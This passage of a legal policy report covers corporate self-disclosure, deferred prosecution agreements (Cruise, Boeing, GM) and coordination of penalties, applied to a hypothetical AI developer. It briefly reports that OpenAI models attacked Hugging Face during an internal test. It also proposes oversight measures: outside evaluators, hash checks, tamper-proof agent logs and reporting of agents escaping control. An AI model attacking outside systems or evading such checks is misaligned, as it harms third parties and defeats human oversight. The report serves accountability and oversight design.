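The main argument for giving credit is that prosecutors need inside help. Companies know where the records are and which employees understand them, and this advantage is even greater when the evidence consists of model logs. *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases* argues that disclosures help the department pursue guilty individuals quickly and compensate victims. Extreme produced nearly 400,000 documents and translated some of them. Investigators would have needed much longer to obtain these documents from Russia.

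The first cases are only weak evidence that the policy itself leads companies to disclose violations. Extreme disclosed its violations more than three years before the policy existed, and Balt settled nine days after it was introduced. Both companies may have responded to earlier versions of the policy or simply feared discovery. Experts interviewed by Corporate Compliance Insights questioned whether the new policy would much affect companies' decisions to report.

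Critics also object that prosecutors still have too much discretion. A company must decide whether to disclose before it knows whether prosecutors will consider the harm too severe or the report too late. The CEP encourages prosecutors to tell the company early whether it qualifies, but Gibson Dunn's *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s First Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure* (2026) notes that the policy sets no deadline. Under a Manhattan policy that the CEP replaced after two weeks, companies were to get a conditional answer within two to three weeks. Some discretion is hard to avoid in AI cases because nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm, but a deadline for an initial answer would be easier to set.

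Discretion can also lead to unequal treatment. Gibson Dunn expects companies to keep looking for the office most likely to treat them well, even though all offices now follow the same text. A memo reported in MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* told prosecutors in the department's new Fraud Division to follow the department-wide policies, which should help. Large companies also have an advantage because they can pay for long investigations and expensive repairs. Bosch, for example, added 66 people to its trade compliance staff. The policy tells prosecutors to consider a company's size and finances when judging its cooperation, but a small AI developer might still struggle to reconstruct what thousands of agents did.

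The most troubling objection is that companies can earn leniency by blaming junior staff. In the Justice Department's *In re Universities Space Research Association*, a case from before the CEP, a research organisation reported an employee who had concealed an illegal export. He was sentenced to 20 months in prison, and prosecutors did not charge his employer. He had fabricated evidence to hide what he had done, so his punishment does not show that his employer made him a scapegoat. But a company that investigates itself has a reason to find that its senior managers were not involved.

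The policy tries to prevent this by requiring the company to disclose facts about everyone involved and to discipline supervisors who failed in their duties. Prosecutors would still have to check the company's account. At Company X, the engineer's name is on the failed test, but the decision to release the model may have been made in a meeting with no minutes. Before giving the company credit, prosecutors should find out who received the engineer's result and interview her without the company's lawyers present.

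## Settling a criminal case by deferred prosecution

A company that discloses too late for a declination can still avoid a conviction. In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file a criminal charge and suspend it, then drop it if the company meets the agreed terms. Prosecutors have used DPAs with banks, aircraft makers and car companies, and in 2024 with the self-driving car company Cruise.

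### How an agreement works

Prosecutors usually start by filing a criminal information, a written charge that needs no grand jury because the company waives its right to one. The company admits a detailed statement of facts and promises not to contradict it in public. If the agreement fails, prosecutors can normally show the statement to a jury, which leaves the company little to dispute.

Once a charge is filed, the Speedy Trial Act normally requires a federal trial to begin within 70 days. The Act pauses this period while prosecutors defer the case under a written agreement, "with the approval of the court", so that the defendant can demonstrate good conduct. The company also gives up the right to argue later that the time limit for prosecution has passed.

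The company then pays a fine and often gives up its gains or compensates victims. For about three years, it must cooperate with investigators, report new crimes and run a compliance program. Prosecutors may appoint an independent monitor to check this, or let the company report on itself. Since May 2025, the Justice Department's Criminal Division has told its prosecutors to require a monitor only if the benefits outweigh the cost.

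Prosecutors normally decide for themselves whether the company has kept its promises. They can take the charge to trial if it hasn't, or ask a judge to dismiss it if it has. In a 2015 DPA, General Motors (GM) admitted that it had failed to disclose a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, and had misled consumers about it. Insurance Journal's *Government Ends Criminal Case Over GM Handling of Ignition Switch Defect* (2018) links the defect to 124 deaths. GM paid $900 million and had a monitor for three years before a judge dismissed the case.

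An agreement can also end early. In August 2026 a court dismissed the charge against Freepoint, a commodities trader accused of bribery, almost four months before its DPA was due to expire. The Justice Department had asked for the dismissal, according to Willkie's *DOJ requests early dismissal of Freepoint DPA* (2026).

The table compares a DPA with the alternatives.

| | Declination | Non-prosecution agreement (NPA) | DPA | Guilty plea |
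|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge in court | None | Normally none | Filed, then suspended | Filed |
| What the company admits | Sometimes nothing | Normally a statement of facts | Normally a statement of facts | Guilt |
| Judge's role | None | Normally none | Approves the pause and the final dismissal | Accepts or rejects the plea and passes sentence |
| Conviction | No | No | No, if the company completes the terms | Yes |
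| If the company breaks its promises | Prosecutors may reconsider | Prosecutors can file a charge | Prosecutors can take the existing charge to trial | The judge can punish a breach of probation |

Similar conduct can lead to different settlements. In 2022 the US Attorney's office in San Francisco gave Uber a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), in which the company accepted responsibility for concealing its 2016 data breach from the Federal Trade Commission. Two years later the same office required Cruise to enter a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) for misleading a different regulator, perhaps because Uber's new managers had disclosed the breach themselves, whereas Cruise offered to cooperate after learning that the government was investigating.

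### What judges can review

An American judge who thinks a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) is too lenient can do very little about it. Fokker Services, a Dutch aerospace company, told US authorities that it had sold aircraft parts to customers in Iran, Sudan and Burma. It agreed to an 18-month DPA and paid $21 million, about as much as it had received for the sales. In 2015 Judge Richard Leon refused to suspend the deadline for bringing the case to trial, partly because prosecutors had charged no individuals and required no monitor. An appeals court overturned his decision in 2016, ruling that a judge can't reject a DPA because he disagrees with the prosecutors' charging decisions.

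The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., overruled the trial judge in *United States v. Fokker Services* (2016). It held that a judge may check that a deferred prosecution agreement is really meant to let the company show good conduct, rather than to evade the trial deadline. The judge may not ask whether the charges or the terms are tough enough, because the Constitution leaves charging decisions to the executive branch.

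A dispute over the bank HSBC settled what role a judge has after approving a DPA. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion for failing to stop drug traffickers from laundering money and for breaking sanctions laws. Judge John Gleeson approved the DPA but insisted on supervising it, and prosecutors filed the monitor's report with his court. When a customer asked to read the report, Gleeson ordered its release with redactions. An appeals court reversed that order in 2017. It held that a judge has no continuing role in a DPA unless there are signs of misconduct, and that the public therefore had no right to see the report. A monitor's findings about an AI developer could stay secret for the same reason, unless the agreement required publication.

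Judges have slightly more say at the end, because prosecutors need a court's permission to dismiss a charge. Judges rarely refuse it. In August 2026, one judge partly refused a Justice Department request, dismissing fraud charges against the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani but keeping the charges against some co-defendants, as CBS News' *Judge grants DOJ's request to dismiss charges against billionaire Adani* reported.

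British law gives judges much more control. Under the Crime and Courts Act 2013, prosecutors must go to court twice. During negotiations, a judge considers at a private hearing whether a DPA is likely to be in the interests of justice. The DPA takes effect only if the judge finds at a final hearing that it is in the interests of justice and that its terms are "fair, reasonable and proportionate". The judge must give reasons in public.

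In 2017 Sir Brian Leveson approved a £497 million agreement with the engine maker Rolls-Royce over bribery in several countries. He admitted that he had first wondered when any company would be prosecuted if Rolls-Royce was not, but the company's extraordinary cooperation persuaded him to approve the agreement. British judges approved all 12 agreements the Serious Fraud Office brought to them between 2015 and 2021, so judicial review may not make settlements much tougher. But it forces prosecutors to defend a settlement before it takes effect, and it produces a public explanation that an American DPA may lack.

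British DPAs are available only for listed economic crimes. A prosecutor could offer one to Company X for defrauding customers, but not for corporate manslaughter.

### The Cruise case

GM owned most of Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Cruise's deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) is the closest precedent for an AI developer, because the company admitted leaving the worst fact out of a mandatory safety report.

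On October 2, 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian at a crossing and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. The car's sensors did not detect that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching seven miles per hour.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA by video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. The report Cruise filed that afternoon had to cover events before, during and after the crash, but it also omitted the dragging, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

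The *Consent Order*, NHTSA's civil settlement with Cruise, records that the company had already sent NHTSA the full video earlier the same day. Cruise still omitted the dragging from a second report on October 11 and did not add it until November 3. Sending the video did not protect Cruise from a civil penalty or a criminal charge. An AI developer that sent a regulator millions of lines of logs with a misleading summary could expect the same response, especially because the important lines would be much harder to find than a scene in a short video.

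On October 3, a Cruise employee told the California Public Utilities Commission by phone that the car had stopped immediately on impact. The commission did not receive the full video until October 19. Five days later, Cruise claimed in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators. The commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) called the claim misleading and noted that a company can break the commission's honesty rule without intending to.

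By January 2024, NHTSA, the Justice Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and California agencies were investigating Cruise (OPB, *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies*). Four authorities had acted by the end of the year.

| Authority | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Risk to the public and incomplete disclosure | Suspended the driverless permit on October 24, 2023 |
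| California Public Utilities Commission | 15 days without a full account | $112,500 in June 2024 |
| NHTSA | Two incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting, from September 2024 |
| Federal prosecutors | Falsifying a record to influence an investigation | $500,000 and a three-year DPA, from November 2024 |

Cruise first offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000. In a later ruling, the commission asked why Cruise should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days, and Cruise raised its offer to that total, $112,500. Claims Journal (2024) describes this as the maximum allowed, though the original order had also mentioned a law with penalties of up to $100,000 per offence.

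The criminal fine was small too, because $500,000 is the usual legal maximum for a corporate felony unless prosecutors can base the fine on gains or losses. The three fines totaled about $2.1 million. The crash had other, much larger consequences for Cruise. Claims Journal reports that the chief executive and a co-founder resigned, that the company dismissed nine other executives and a quarter of its staff, and that GM settled with the injured woman for at least $8 million.

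Prosecutors credited Cruise with conducting a thorough investigation and publishing the findings. Cruise had also volunteered facts that prosecutors could not otherwise have obtained, shared some legally privileged documents, made witnesses available and parted with the employees it held responsible. The deferred prosecution agreement required Cruise to have a safety compliance program and report to prosecutors every year, but the announcement did not mention a monitor or charges against individuals.

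In a report published in January 2024, Cruise's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had intended to mislead them. Yet ten months later, Cruise admitted a crime that requires intent. Prosecutors may have had better evidence, or Cruise may have preferred a small fine to a trial. Because no court heard the evidence, the public can't tell which.

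On December 10, 2024, less than four weeks after the DPA, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business (Fortune, 2024). GM bought out Cruise's other shareholders in February 2025, closed the robotaxi service and moved the remaining technical work into its own operations.

The DPA remained in force after the service closed, and it runs until November 2027 unless prosecutors end it early. Cruise still exists as a legal entity, and in September 2026 it was fighting a lawsuit by GM's investors (Law360's *Cruise Says GM Investors Can't Pursue Robotaxi Fraud Suit*). But its program for reporting robotaxi crashes honestly has little use now that it has no robotaxis, so nobody will learn whether the program would have worked. An AI developer could also sell its models or merge with a competitor within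 months of signing a DPA, so the agreement should bind whoever takes over the models and the team that runs them.

### The Boeing case

Boeing's case shows how little may happen when a company breaks a DPA. Two crashes of its 737 Max, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In January 2021, prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about changes to a flight-control system. They filed a three-year DPA the same day. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and the agreement did not require an independent monitor.

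On January 5, 2024, two days before the three-year agreement ended, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 Max in flight. That May, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate compliance program against fraud. Boeing maintained that it had kept its promises, but in July it agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor.

Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement in December 2024, objecting to its diversity requirement for choosing the monitor and to the small role it gave the court. His decision ended up helping Boeing, because the company could now challenge the case against it and a new administration took office during the six months of renegotiation (Fortune, 2025). The Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. A conviction could have threatened Boeing's contracts with the Defense Department and NASA, although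 The Standard's *US judge approves Trump administrations decision to drop Boeing criminal case* notes that agencies could have waived any restrictions.

Under a non-prosecution agreement signed on May 29, 2025, Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion, including about $455 million for its own safety and compliance programs. Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor.

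O'Connor granted the request to dismiss the charge on November 6, 2025, though he disagreed with it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge O'Connor Grants the Government's Motion to Dismiss the Conspiracy Charge* (2025), a post by the families' lawyer, quotes his finding that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". O'Connor called the department's argument that it might lose at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a statement admitting every element of the crime. He believed that earlier decisions, including one from 1975 that The Texas Lawbook discusses, prevented him from denying the request just because he disagreed about the public interest.

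The families then went to the Fifth Circuit appeals court, where three judges ruled against them (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). The judges would not consider objections to the 2021 agreement because Boeing's breach had ended it. They found that prosecutors had properly consulted the families about the NPA, and that the law on victims' rights gave the court no power to review whether dismissing the case was right. The court refused a rehearing in May 2026, and its decision became final in June. The court did not decide whether a DPA or an NPA can ever be set aside because prosecutors broke the rules in making it.

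Boeing agreed that if it breaks the non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors may bring any charge that was not time-barred on the day it signed. But prosecutors could make the same threat in 2024 and also had a confession, and they still accepted a weaker settlement than they had first demanded.

The families did win one argument in 2022, when O'Connor found that they were victims of the fraud because Boeing's lies had directly and proximately harmed them. Prosecutors had broken the law by negotiating the 2021 agreement without consulting them. If a developer's lie to a federal regulator keeps an unsafe AI model in use and people die, the victims' families could claim the same right to be heard before any settlement.

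### Whether companies offend again

There is no reliable figure for how often companies commit new crimes after a DPA. Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said in October 2021 that 10 to 20 percent of significant corporate criminal settlements involved a company that had settled with the Justice Department before.

This is worrying, but it does not mean that 10 to 20 percent of companies with DPAs reoffend. The figure includes only misconduct that prosecutors discovered and settled, and some of the earlier settlements were guilty pleas. Large companies are also likely to appear more than once because they have more employees who might break the law. To learn whether DPAs work, researchers would need to compare similar companies that received different outcomes, which is difficult because prosecutors tend to offer DPAs to more cooperative companies.

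Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether DPAs work. GM finished its DPA in 2018, and five years later its subsidiary Cruise misled the same regulator. Different people were involved, so this is weak evidence that the first agreement failed, but the staff who wrote Cruise's reports plainly had not learned from GM's experience. Prosecutors did enforce the 2019 DPA of the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson after it breached the agreement by withholding information. Ericsson pleaded guilty in 2023 and paid another $207 million.

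A conviction doesn't guarantee better behaviour either. In 2016 a San Francisco jury convicted the utility PG&E of breaking pipeline safety laws and obstructing the investigation of an explosion that killed eight people. The judge imposed a $3 million fine, five years of probation and a monitor. During the probation, PG&E's equipment started a wildfire, and the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. When the probation ended, Judge William Alsup, who had supervised its last years, called PG&E "a continuing menace to California".

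### Terms for an AI developer

Suppose prosecutors charge Company X with defrauding customers by selling a model whose promised safeguard had failed. A standard deferred prosecution agreement would require the company to improve its compliance program. Boeing's case suggests that this requirement is too vague, because prosecutors needed more than three years to decide that Boeing had not met it. A better agreement would set duties that an outsider could check within weeks.

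Company X could give an independent evaluator continuing access to its released and unreleased models, full test transcripts, monitoring alerts and staff. Prosecutors would approve the evaluator and set the scope of its work, because OpenAI itself had set the narrow limits on what METR and Redwood Research could study. The evaluator would send each report to prosecutors and the company at the same time, and a short public version would follow without trade secrets or security details.

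The evaluator would notice immediately if the company refused access, but might not notice a model the company had kept off its list. The evaluator could look for unlisted models by comparing the list with records of computing use, because training an advanced model takes so much computing power that it would be difficult to hide.

The agreement could also bar the company from releasing a model until the evaluator confirmed that each promised safeguard worked. Company X would have to name the safeguard, the test and the highest acceptable failure rate in advance. The rule should cover powerful agents used inside the company, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. It should also specify which models it covers by their computing power or abilities, because several generations of models would appear during a three-year agreement.

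To detect a breach, the evaluator could record a cryptographic hash of the version it tested and compare it with the hash of the version in use. It could also open ordinary customer accounts and try to defeat the safeguards without warning the company. Because test results can make a model look safer than it is, the evaluator would also need to examine a sample of real use.

NHTSA's settlement with Cruise is a useful model for incident reporting. Cruise had to review all its past crash reports, and it added missing details to four of them. It also had to send NHTSA a plan for reporting incidents objectively, meet with the agency every 90 days, and report regularly on software updates, traffic violations and the scale of its operations. One report had to include any safety benchmarks that would require Cruise to reduce its operations.

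Company X could similarly review its earlier incident reports and then report every serious loss of control over an agent within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. Each report would describe what happened before, during and after it, and include any earlier test that had predicted it. Every three months, the company would list major model updates, the number of agents it was running, and the results that would make it pause their use. The evaluator could look for unreported incidents by comparing the reports with a random sample of monitoring alerts and with complaints from other companies. Employees should be able to contact the evaluator without telling their managers.

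These checks depend on accurate records. The company would have to send a copy of its agents' logs to storage that neither the agents nor their developers could alter. An unexplained difference between this copy and the company's own logs would be a warning sign, though a prosecutor would still need to find out whether a person, an agent or a technical fault had caused it.

The agreement must also define what counts as a breach. If every failed safeguard could lead to a trial, staff would have a strong reason to stop looking for failures. A fairer rule would let the company report and fix a failure without penalty, but would make it a breach to conceal one or to release a model without the evaluator's confirmation. For smaller lapses, such as a late report, prosecutors could extend the agreement or collect a payment fixed in advance, so that they would not have to choose between a full prosecution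 and doing nothing.

There are good objections to such an agreement. Prosecutors are not AI safety experts, and they would write detailed rules for one company in private negotiations, without the public consultation a regulator would normally hold. The evaluator would depend on fees from the company it was judging. Few people have the skills for the job, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. Paying the evaluator from a fund that prosecutors control would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it.

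### The case for taking a prosecution to judgment

A trial could answer open questions in AI law that a DPA cannot, such as how a court would apply intent to the acts of an AI agent, and whether a company can be reckless about a model's behaviour. If every developer settles, these questions will stay open, and prosecutors' view of the law will in practice govern the industry. The conviction of Uber's Joseph Sullivan, by contrast, led to an appeals court decision that other executives and their lawyers can study.

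A trial also tests the facts in public. Cruise's admission left it unclear whether anyone had meant to deceive NHTSA, and a jury would have had to decide. The threat of prosecution is more credible if prosecutors sometimes carry it out, and they can convict even a very large technology company. In November 2026, after a three-month trial, a jury found Huawei and three of its subsidiaries guilty of crimes including sanctions violations and stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations, Fraud* (2026).

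But prosecutors first announced charges against Huawei in January 2019, almost eight years before the verdict. An AI developer could replace its models many times in that period, whereas a DPA could impose safety checks within months. Prosecutors may also lose, as they did against Ford, and an acquittal would leave them unable to impose any safeguards.

The traditional argument for DPAs is that a conviction can destroy a company and harm innocent employees. Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm with about 28,000 employees in the United States, collapsed after its 2002 conviction for obstruction, which the Supreme Court later overturned. Andersen may not be typical, though, because a convicted accounting firm could no longer audit public companies. The lawyer Gabriel Markoff studied publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction.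 A convicted frontier developer might lose government contracts, but most of its customers could legally continue to use its models.

A guilty plea can combine some of the advantages of both approaches. The company is convicted, and a judge can make outside evaluation and incident reporting conditions of probation for up to five years. The judge, rather than the prosecutors alone, decides whether the company has broken those conditions. This supervision can fail, as it did with PG&E, but Judge Alsup at least held public hearings and said openly that it had failed.

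If a few employees left the failed test out of Company X's report, and new managers disclosed the omission and dismissed those employees, a DPA with strict terms would probably protect the public sooner than a trial. If senior executives ordered the omission and kept selling the model while people were in danger, prosecutors should insist on at least a guilty plea from the company and charge the executives. Prosecutors should do the same if Company X had broken an earlier agreement.

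## Dividing penalties between authorities

Even if Company X signed a deferred prosecution agreement or pleaded guilty, California could still sue it over the same release, and the European Commission could still fine it. Each authority sets its penalty under its own law, and no US law caps the total. Whether the company pays twice for the same misconduct depends mostly on prosecutors' discretion.

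### The policy against piling on

In May 2018, the US Justice Department adopted a policy on duplicate penalties, which is section 1-12.100 of the Justice Manual. Lawyers call it the "anti-piling on" policy. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Reaffirms Anti-Piling On Policy* (2025) traces the term to American football, where players sometimes jump on an opponent who is already down.

The policy reminds prosecutors that they must not use their criminal powers unfairly to extract extra civil payments. For example, a prosecutor should not offer to drop charges against a company if it pays a regulator another $10 million. This rule is hard to enforce, because a company negotiating with both the prosecutor and the regulator knows about the possible charges even if nobody mentions them.

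Under Justice Department policy, when several parts of the department pursue a company for the same misconduct, they should coordinate to avoid unnecessary duplicate fines and forfeitures (the surrender of money or property connected with a crime). The policy is weaker on outside authorities, since prosecutors need only "endeavor, as appropriate" to consider what the company pays to other federal agencies, states or foreign governments.

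The Department of Justice tells prosecutors who are deciding how far to share out the penalties to consider how egregious the misconduct was, what penalties the law requires, and whether coordination would delay the settlement. It also tells them to consider how promptly and fully the company disclosed the misconduct to the department and cooperated with it. Under the policy, this last factor is separate from any help the company gave other authorities, so Company X could be completely open with California and still do badly on it.

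The policy covers only penalties for the same misconduct. California's utilities commission and the federal car safety regulator penalised Cruise for different statements, so those two penalties were not clearly duplicates. Prosecutors can still seek compensation for victims or recover money the government lost.

In June 2025 the Criminal Division added a further test based on where the money goes. Galeotti (2025), in *Guidance on Coordinating Corporate Resolution Penalties*, told prosecutors not to give up money that could repay a crime's own victims unless the other authority has an effective way to repay them. Federal criminal fines go into the Crime Victims Fund, which supports crime victims in general. Prosecutors also generally shouldn't reduce these fines to reflect a penalty paid to another US authority, unless that authority also spends the money on victims. In the memo's example,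 a penalty that goes into a state's general treasury usually earns no credit.

The rule for foreign authorities is more flexible. Prosecutors weigh the needs of the victims fund against other factors, such as where the harm occurred and which authority found the key evidence. A European Commission fine could therefore reduce Company X's federal fine more easily than a California penalty could.

The company must ask for a coordinated settlement well before it settles with the other authority. It usually has to pay that authority within a year of the federal settlement. The memo binds only the Criminal Division, so a local US Attorney's office could still follow the Justice Manual alone.

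Lawyers disagree about how much the memo changes. Arnold & Porter considers it largely consistent with the 2018 policy. WilmerHale's *New Internal DOJ Guidance On Compensating Victims And Coordinating Corporate Penalties* (2025) warns that companies may receive less credit and pay more in total, and notes that the memo does not explain how to reconcile the two policies. For a developer facing state penalties, WilmerHale's reading fits the memo's example better.

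### Why double jeopardy rarely helps

The Fifth Amendment forbids putting anyone "twice in jeopardy" for the same offence, but this protects only against a second criminal prosecution or punishment. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), a federal banking regulator had made three men pay penalties of $12,500 to $16,500 over improper loans and barred them from banking without its permission. Prosecutors then charged them over the same loans. The Supreme Court allowed the prosecution because the earlier penalties were civil.

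*Hudson* applied the same "clearest proof" standard as *Ward*, the oil-spill case. A court considers, for example, whether liability depends on guilty knowledge and whether the penalty is excessive for its civil purpose. A deterrent effect alone does not make a penalty criminal, because most civil penalties deter people. A civil penalty under SB 53 would therefore probably not block a later prosecution.

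The Court had briefly given defendants more protection. *United States v. Halper* (1989) restricted a civil penalty of up to $130,000 against a man already convicted of submitting 65 false medical claims, which had cost the government $585. In *Hudson* the justices rejected that approach as unworkable. They noted that the Constitution separately forbids excessive fines, but a fine breaks that rule only if it is grossly disproportionate to the offence.

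A state and the federal government may also each bring a criminal case over the same act. Terance Gamble pleaded guilty in Alabama to possessing a gun as a convicted felon, and federal prosecutors then charged him over the same gun. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court upheld the second prosecution by seven votes to two. It reasoned that the two governments are separate sovereigns, so one act that breaks both their laws is two offences.

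Other rules soften this. The Justice Department's policy is not to prosecute after a state case about the same acts unless a substantial federal interest remains unprotected. California law goes further and generally bars a state prosecution of anyone already convicted or acquitted in another US jurisdiction for the same act. But a deferred prosecution agreement normally ends without a conviction or an acquittal, so Company X could complete one and still face state charges.

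### The European rule against a second punishment

European law protects companies better, because a fine can count as criminal whatever the legislature calls it. The European Court of Human Rights considers the nature of the offence and the severity of the possible penalty as well as the label. It also asks whether the two cases rest on the same facts, even if the legal definitions of the offences differ.

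Despite this apparent bar, the court allowed parallel proceedings in *A and B v. Norway* (2016). One of the applicants had left about 3.26 million kroner out of his tax return. The tax office imposed a 30 percent penalty, and about three months later a Norwegian court sentenced him to a year in prison for tax fraud. Both punishments were criminal in nature and concerned the same omission, but the court found no violation because the two cases were "sufficiently closely connected in substance and in time" to form a single response.

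The European Court of Human Rights asks whether the two cases address different aspects of the misconduct, whether the person could have foreseen both, and whether the authorities avoided collecting and assessing the same evidence twice. Above all, it asks whether the second authority took the first penalty into account, as the Norwegian judge had. Running the cases at the same time is not enough. Finland lost several cases in which tax officials and criminal courts had worked in parallel but ignored each other's penalties. In *Bragi Guðmundur Kristjánsson v. Iceland* (2021), the court found against Iceland because its tax and criminal cases were too loosely connected and the investigations overlapped considerably.

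The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains its own version of the rule. *bpost* (2022), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned the discounts a Belgian postal company gave to bulk customers. The postal regulator fined the company €2.3 million in 2011. The competition authority then fined it €37.4 million over the same discounts, taking the first fine into account. A court later annulled the first fine because the pricing was not discriminatory.

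The EU court said that the second fine could stand on three conditions:

- Clear rules let the company predict that both authorities might act and that they would coordinate.
- The authorities did coordinate, and acted within a short time of each other.
- The penalties together matched the seriousness of the offences.

The two laws must also have different aims, such as opening up the postal market and protecting competition. The judges saw signs that the cases were close enough in time, even though the decisions came almost 17 months apart.

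Suppose the European Commission fines Company X under the AI Act because its model lacked adequate safeguards. Italian prosecutors then charge the company over the same release with failing to take safety measures, an offence of the kind envisaged in Italy's Law 132/2025. The fine would probably count as criminal, because it is punitive and can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Once the fine became final, the prosecution could continue only if it met the *bpost* conditions.

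Italy might struggle to meet them. Both laws aim to protect people from unsafe AI, so prosecutors would need to show that the Italian law addressed something different, such as a concrete danger to life. The AI Act requires the Commission to set a proportionate fine but has no detailed procedure for coordinating that fine with a national prosecution. An Italian judge could deduct the fine from any later penalty, but this would not make up for a lack of coordination during the investigations.

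The rule would not protect Company X if the Commission had fined it for a misleading answer and Italy prosecuted it for the unsafe release, because those are different facts. It also would not protect the manager who approved the release, because the Commission had punished only the company. A prosecution for ordinary manslaughter might also fall outside the Charter, which binds member states only when they apply EU law.

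### When a US agency wants to impose its own fine

In the United States, *SEC v. Jarkesy* limits the fines that a federal agency can impose without a jury. The case concerned a $300,000 penalty against the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Supreme Court applied a two-step test. The first step compares the claim with those that common-law courts once heard, and the remedy is the most important factor in that comparison. If a penalty is meant to punish rather than to restore what someone lost, that strongly suggests the defendant is entitled to a jury.

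The court then asks whether the case falls under an exception for "public rights", which covers areas such as taxation, immigration and foreign commerce. Export-control penalties might qualify because they concern foreign commerce, but a fine for deceiving customers about a model's safety probably would not.

Congress can avoid this limit by making an agency's fine non-binding. In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for fines of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon over their handling of customers' location data. The Federal Communications Commission could not seize the carriers' assets, charge interest or hold an unpaid order against them.

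An AI agency with this power could investigate quickly and propose a fine, but the Justice Department would decide whether to sue for it. This would make it easier to agree on a single total penalty, because the department would also control any federal prosecution. But the department could also abandon a fine that the agency thought necessary.

*Finding Jarkesy's Limit*, a Notice & Comment article by a lawyer whose organisation represented supporters of the commission in the case, describes the ruling as a check on challenges to agency fines. Another Notice & Comment article objects that the ruling gives agencies a template for avoiding *Jarkesy*. The objection has some merit, because a company may pay a non-binding fine to stay on good terms with its regulator.

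The Supreme Court may rule more broadly in a challenge by Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm that the Labor Department fined about $500,000 over its treatment of temporary foreign workers. An appeals court held that the case belonged in a federal court. The Supreme Court heard the case on November 10, 2026, and has not yet ruled. According to NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026), the justices seemed divided, and the government's lawyer called sending every civil penalty to the courts "kind of the nuclear option". A broad victory for the farm could threaten export-control fines, but it would not affect SB 53, because California's attorney general already has to sue for penalties under that law.

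### Dividing the bill for Company X

Suppose Company X made $20 million from customers who paid for the promised safeguard, and cooperated only after prosecutors found out. Prosecutors set a fine of $20 million and demand that the company forfeit its $20 million gain.

California also sues. It seeks $2 million for two violations of SB 53 and $10 million under the Unfair Competition Law, or $2,500 for each of 4,000 customers who saw the false claim. The penalties it seeks total $12 million. It also asks the court to make Company X refund $20 million to the customers.

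The table shows three ways to settle the two cases. The last column assumes that California's penalty goes into its general treasury.

| | No coordination | Full crediting | June 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal criminal fine | $20 million | $8 million | $20 million |
| Federal forfeiture | $20 million | None | None |
| California's civil penalty | $12 million | $12 million | $12 million |
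| Refunds to customers | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| **Total** | **$72 million** | **$40 million** | **$52 million** |

Without coordination, Company X gives up the same $20 million gain twice. With full crediting, prosecutors drop the forfeiture because the customers are getting their money back through California, and they subtract the state's $12 million from the criminal fine. Under the 2025 guidance, prosecutors can still drop the forfeiture because the state has an effective way to repay the victims, but they would normally not reduce the fine.

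The customers receive $20 million in every case. Full crediting saves Company X $12 million in federal criminal fines, most of which would have supported victims of other crimes.

Coordination has benefits. Removing the second $20 million is easy to justify because the company profited from the sale only once. A company that knows the total it owes can also settle with all the authorities at once, instead of fighting the first because it fears what the second will demand. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the total falls from about 14 percent of revenue to 8 percent. That could leave more money for safety work, although the policy does not require the company to spend it that way.

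By contrast, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $72 million in about 32 hours and $40 million in about 18, so it may see either total as a business cost.

If Company X cared only about money, it would break the rules whenever the chance of getting caught was below its $20 million gain divided by the total bill. That threshold is 28 percent without coordination, 38 percent under the 2025 guidance, and 50 percent with full crediting. Outsiders may never learn of a failed internal test, so the real chance could easily be lower than any of these. The gain could also be much larger than $20 million if an early release gave the company a lead over its rivals.

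Prosecutors can respond by giving less credit, because the Justice Manual lets them consider how egregious the misconduct was. A sensible approach would be to remove duplicate forfeiture in every case, but reduce the fine only if the remaining total would still make the violation unprofitable, given the chance that it would go undetected.

A large European fine would make the choice harder. If the Commission fined the $20 billion developer the maximum 3 percent, or $600 million, for the same misconduct, full credit for that payment would reduce the US criminal fine to zero. The company would have paid far more than in any of the three American settlements, but no criminal fine would go to the Crime Victims Fund.

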